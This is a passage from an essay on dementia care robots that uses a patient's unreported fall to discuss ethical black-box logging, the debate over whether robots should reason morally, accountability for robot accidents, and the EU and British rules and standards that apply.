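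| What it took her condition to be | Unknown; last seen walking at 13:50 | Whether it wrongly assumed that she was well |
| Which options it rejected, and why | Go to the kitchen and look: rejected because the camera is unreliable | Whether it had a better option, such as asking aloud if she was all right |
| When it should have called someone, and whether it did | Fall detection lost for 10 minutes: call due at 14:12; call failed | Whether the fault lay in the rule, the robot's judgment or the connection |

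The entry about her condition matters most in dementia care. As with pain, the robot must record a missing reading as "unknown", or readers of the log will think it checked and found her well. It should also record how it interpreted her words, because "refused help" and "said no, but may not have understood the question" describe the same reply but justify different actions.

The robot should call the manager when it loses the ability to detect a fall, without waiting for evidence that Rose has fallen. Rose's robot never had that evidence, but it did have evidence that it could no longer look after her. Calling the manager then might have brought someone to her door.

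The robot may also record too rarely to capture an accident. The draft standard suggests saving movements every two seconds and camera images every ten. If a slip takes one second, a camera pointed the right way has only about a one in ten chance of catching it. When the recorder is full, it overwrites its oldest entries. If it holds 24 hours of data and someone finds the patient 30 hours after a fall, it will already have overwritten the record of the fall.

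Longer storage would solve this problem but would keep more of what she says and does at home, including arguments and phone calls. One compromise is for the robot to keep its short written entries for months and delete sound and pictures after a day or two. It could also stop deleting anything once it has gone several hours without detecting her, which would preserve the recordings even if it had missed the fall.

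### The case against a moral role

None of the six recommendations would give Rose's robot the ability to reason about right and wrong. A backup connection and a different cleaning product would have got Rose help sooner. This supports the philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, who argue in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) that nobody has given a good reason to build robots that reason morally.

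Researchers usually offer several reasons for building robots that can reason morally. One is that such robots are inevitable because machines increasingly work in places where moral questions arise. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a machine can work in such a place without anyone giving it moral decisions to make. Another is that moral reasoning would prevent harm, but they think "safety" already describes what is needed. They also doubt that moral robots would deserve more public trust, stop people from misusing machines, reason better than humans or teach us much about ethics. They want companies to stop developing moral robots for sale until someone offers better reasons.

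In *Can Robots Be Responsible Moral Agents? And Why Should We Care?* (2017), Amanda Sharkey argues that morality depends on being a living creature with attachments to others, and that robots therefore cannot be responsible for what they do. A robot has no well-being at stake, and no penalty would matter to it. She concludes that people must remain responsible for robots and should be careful about where they use them. A company that calls its robot a moral agent may find it easier to blame the robot for an accident.

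Blame can also fall on powerless people. Winfield and colleagues cite Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator is blamed for a failure largely outside her control. Michelle would fit this role well. She damaged the sensors, but she was following the complex's instructions, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone had warned her.

Care ethics, which starts from people's dependence on one another, raises a deeper objection. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), the political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, meeting it competently and attending to how the person responds. A robot might bring Rose a blanket competently, but it would not care whether she was frightened, and it could not take responsibility for her. On this view, the robot's help would be useful but would not be care. The objection is most serious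 in advanced dementia, when a patient may have few ways to express herself other than how she responds to the person in front of her.

Together, these arguments make a strong case that engineers can make the robot safe, and that any decision beyond safety needs a person who can answer for it and who cares about the patient. If so, giving the robot a moral role would add little protection and could make it less clear who is responsible.

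### Why the robot still needs moral awareness

This argument is weak when the robot and the patient are alone together. Suppose Rose is lying on the floor, telling her robot not to call Barbara, and the robot has a working connection. Better microphones help the robot hear her refusal, but they do not help it decide whether to accept it. The robot will either call Barbara or leave Rose there, and the choice will affect Rose just as much even if the manufacturer says the robot has no moral role.

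Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that the designers make this choice in advance and the robot only carries it out, and they would be right about responsibility. But the designers cannot know whether Rose will be confused, bleeding or merely embarrassed, so their choice works only if the robot has enough moral awareness to tell which of these she is. Having that awareness doesn't make the robot responsible.

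Another reply is that nobody should leave a robot alone with someone who may need such a decision. This is usually right for people with advanced dementia, but when someone with mild dementia lives alone, the alternative to the robot may be leaving her on her own. The objection from care ethics is a good reason not to replace her visitors with a machine, but it gives little guidance for the hours between visits, when the most caring thing the robot can do is notice that she needs a person and get someone to come.

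Salvini and colleagues, of the RoboTIPS project, say that designers should consider giving robots a duty to report and intervene, even if this reduces privacy. The loss of privacy is justified when a woman is lying hurt on the floor, but it would be much harder to justify if the robot told her daughter about every glass of sherry she drank.

Explicit reasons can also make it easier to hold the people behind a robot to account. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes recording a robot's ethical reasoning so that investigators can find out exactly why it decided wrongly. If the log shows that the robot waited four minutes because "the patient did not assent", investigators can find the rule, the people who wrote it and the manager who approved it. If the robot has no explicit rule, they may learn only that it did not move.

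Winfield described on Robohub a laboratory robot that followed fixed rules but could not justify its choices. A robot therefore also has to keep a usable record of how it applied its rules. A company could misuse this record by presenting the robot's reason as an excuse. The Andersons' view that blame belongs to designers and builders is the right safeguard against this. The record should name the person or organisation that approved each rule.

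Adding a human does not guarantee accountability either. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* (2023) warns that people may simply approve a machine's output if they lack the time, training or authority to change it. It describes an English local authority whose software searches social workers' notes for signs of risk and predicts which older people are likely to fall. Call centre staff without a background in care then telephone the people it selects. The staff can choose a suitable service for each person they reach, but they would not notice a woman the software had missed because nobody had recorded her falls.

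People who investigate accidents to prevent more of them may want the same evidence as people who decide who should pay. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposed successor to the ethical black box, would use one certified record for both purposes. This seems reasonable for data from the machine, which will be the same whoever reads it. Witness interviews need more protection. If Michelle thought she could lose her job over what she said, she might not mention the disinfectant, and another cleaner could damage a robot in the same way.

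### What law and standards require

The rules in the table below place duties on the people and companies that make, sell or use a care robot. None of them requires the robot to recognise dementia. Rose's complex is in Britain, where the EU rules do not apply, but a manufacturer that also sells in the EU has to follow them there.

| Rule | Who must act | What it asks | Position in December 2026 |
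|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on exploiting vulnerability | Companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them | Do not exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm | In force since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, emotion recognition | The same | Do not infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons; elsewhere, tell people that the system is in use | Ban since February 2025; duty to inform since August 2026 |
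| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers, with some duties for importers and distributors | Assess and reduce risks, including psychological stress from interacting with the machine | Applies from 20 January 2027; the older Machinery Directive applies until then |
| ISO 13482 | Manufacturers that adopt it | Control physical hazards of personal care robots, including those from wrong autonomous decisions | Voluntary |
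| BS 8611 | Designers that adopt it | Assess ethical risks such as deception, loss of privacy and addiction | Voluntary guidance, revised in 2023 |

The ban on exploiting vulnerability is the most relevant to dementia care. It covers a system's effects as well as its aims, so a company could break it without meaning to harm anyone. A companion robot that repeatedly persuaded a confused man to buy upgrades until he could not pay for heating might well fall under it. It is less clear whether a robot "exploits" a vulnerability that it never detected, but a company that markets the robot for people with dementia shouldn't rely on that doubt.

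The Act's rules on emotion recognition cover systems that infer emotions from biometric data such as a face or voice. Its introductory text excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so the rules cover software that detects fear from such data but not software that detects only pain. The ban on emotion recognition in the workplace stops a robot from monitoring the emotions of a care home's staff, but not from trying to recognise a resident's fear.

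Software that does this normally counts as high-risk under the Act. Its maker would have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible, and the care home would have to keep any logs it controls for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone them to December 2027. The Act exempts personal use, so a daughter who buys a robot for her mother has none of a care home's duties.

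Under another part of the Act, makers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Most people may recognise a wheeled machine with a gripper as such a system, but someone with dementia may mistake it for a burglar. According to the introductory text, makers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, so it is safer for the robot to introduce itself each time.

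Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must adapt a machine's controls and displays to its foreseeable users. Where relevant, an autonomous machine must also respond to people appropriately and tell them what it is about to do. A manufacturer that sells to dementia wards should therefore plan for users who forget what the machine has told them. The Regulation also requires certain self-learning machines to record data about safety decisions and keep it for one year. This record resembles an ethical black box, but its only purpose is to show the authorities that the machine complies, so Rose's family could not demand it under this rule.

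Winfield and colleagues describe ISO 13482 as covering safety hazards but not ethical ones, while the 2016 edition of BS 8611 listed 20 ethical hazards and included advice for designers on reducing them. A designer who used both would consider whether the robot could knock Rose over and whether it could deceive her, but neither standard would enable the robot to determine whether she had understood its question.

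It is also unclear who would investigate an accident. In 2020 Winfield and colleagues suggested that English care homes could report robot accidents to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates care, or to the Health and Safety Executive, which covers workplaces. They doubted that either had the necessary expertise. If the robot was in a private home, the family might be able to turn only to the manufacturer, which has an interest in the findings.

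A new EU directive on product liability will help some families. It covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. But a manufacturer that records very little will have little to disclose. This is a good reason for the law to require a black box in any robot that stays alone with a patient.
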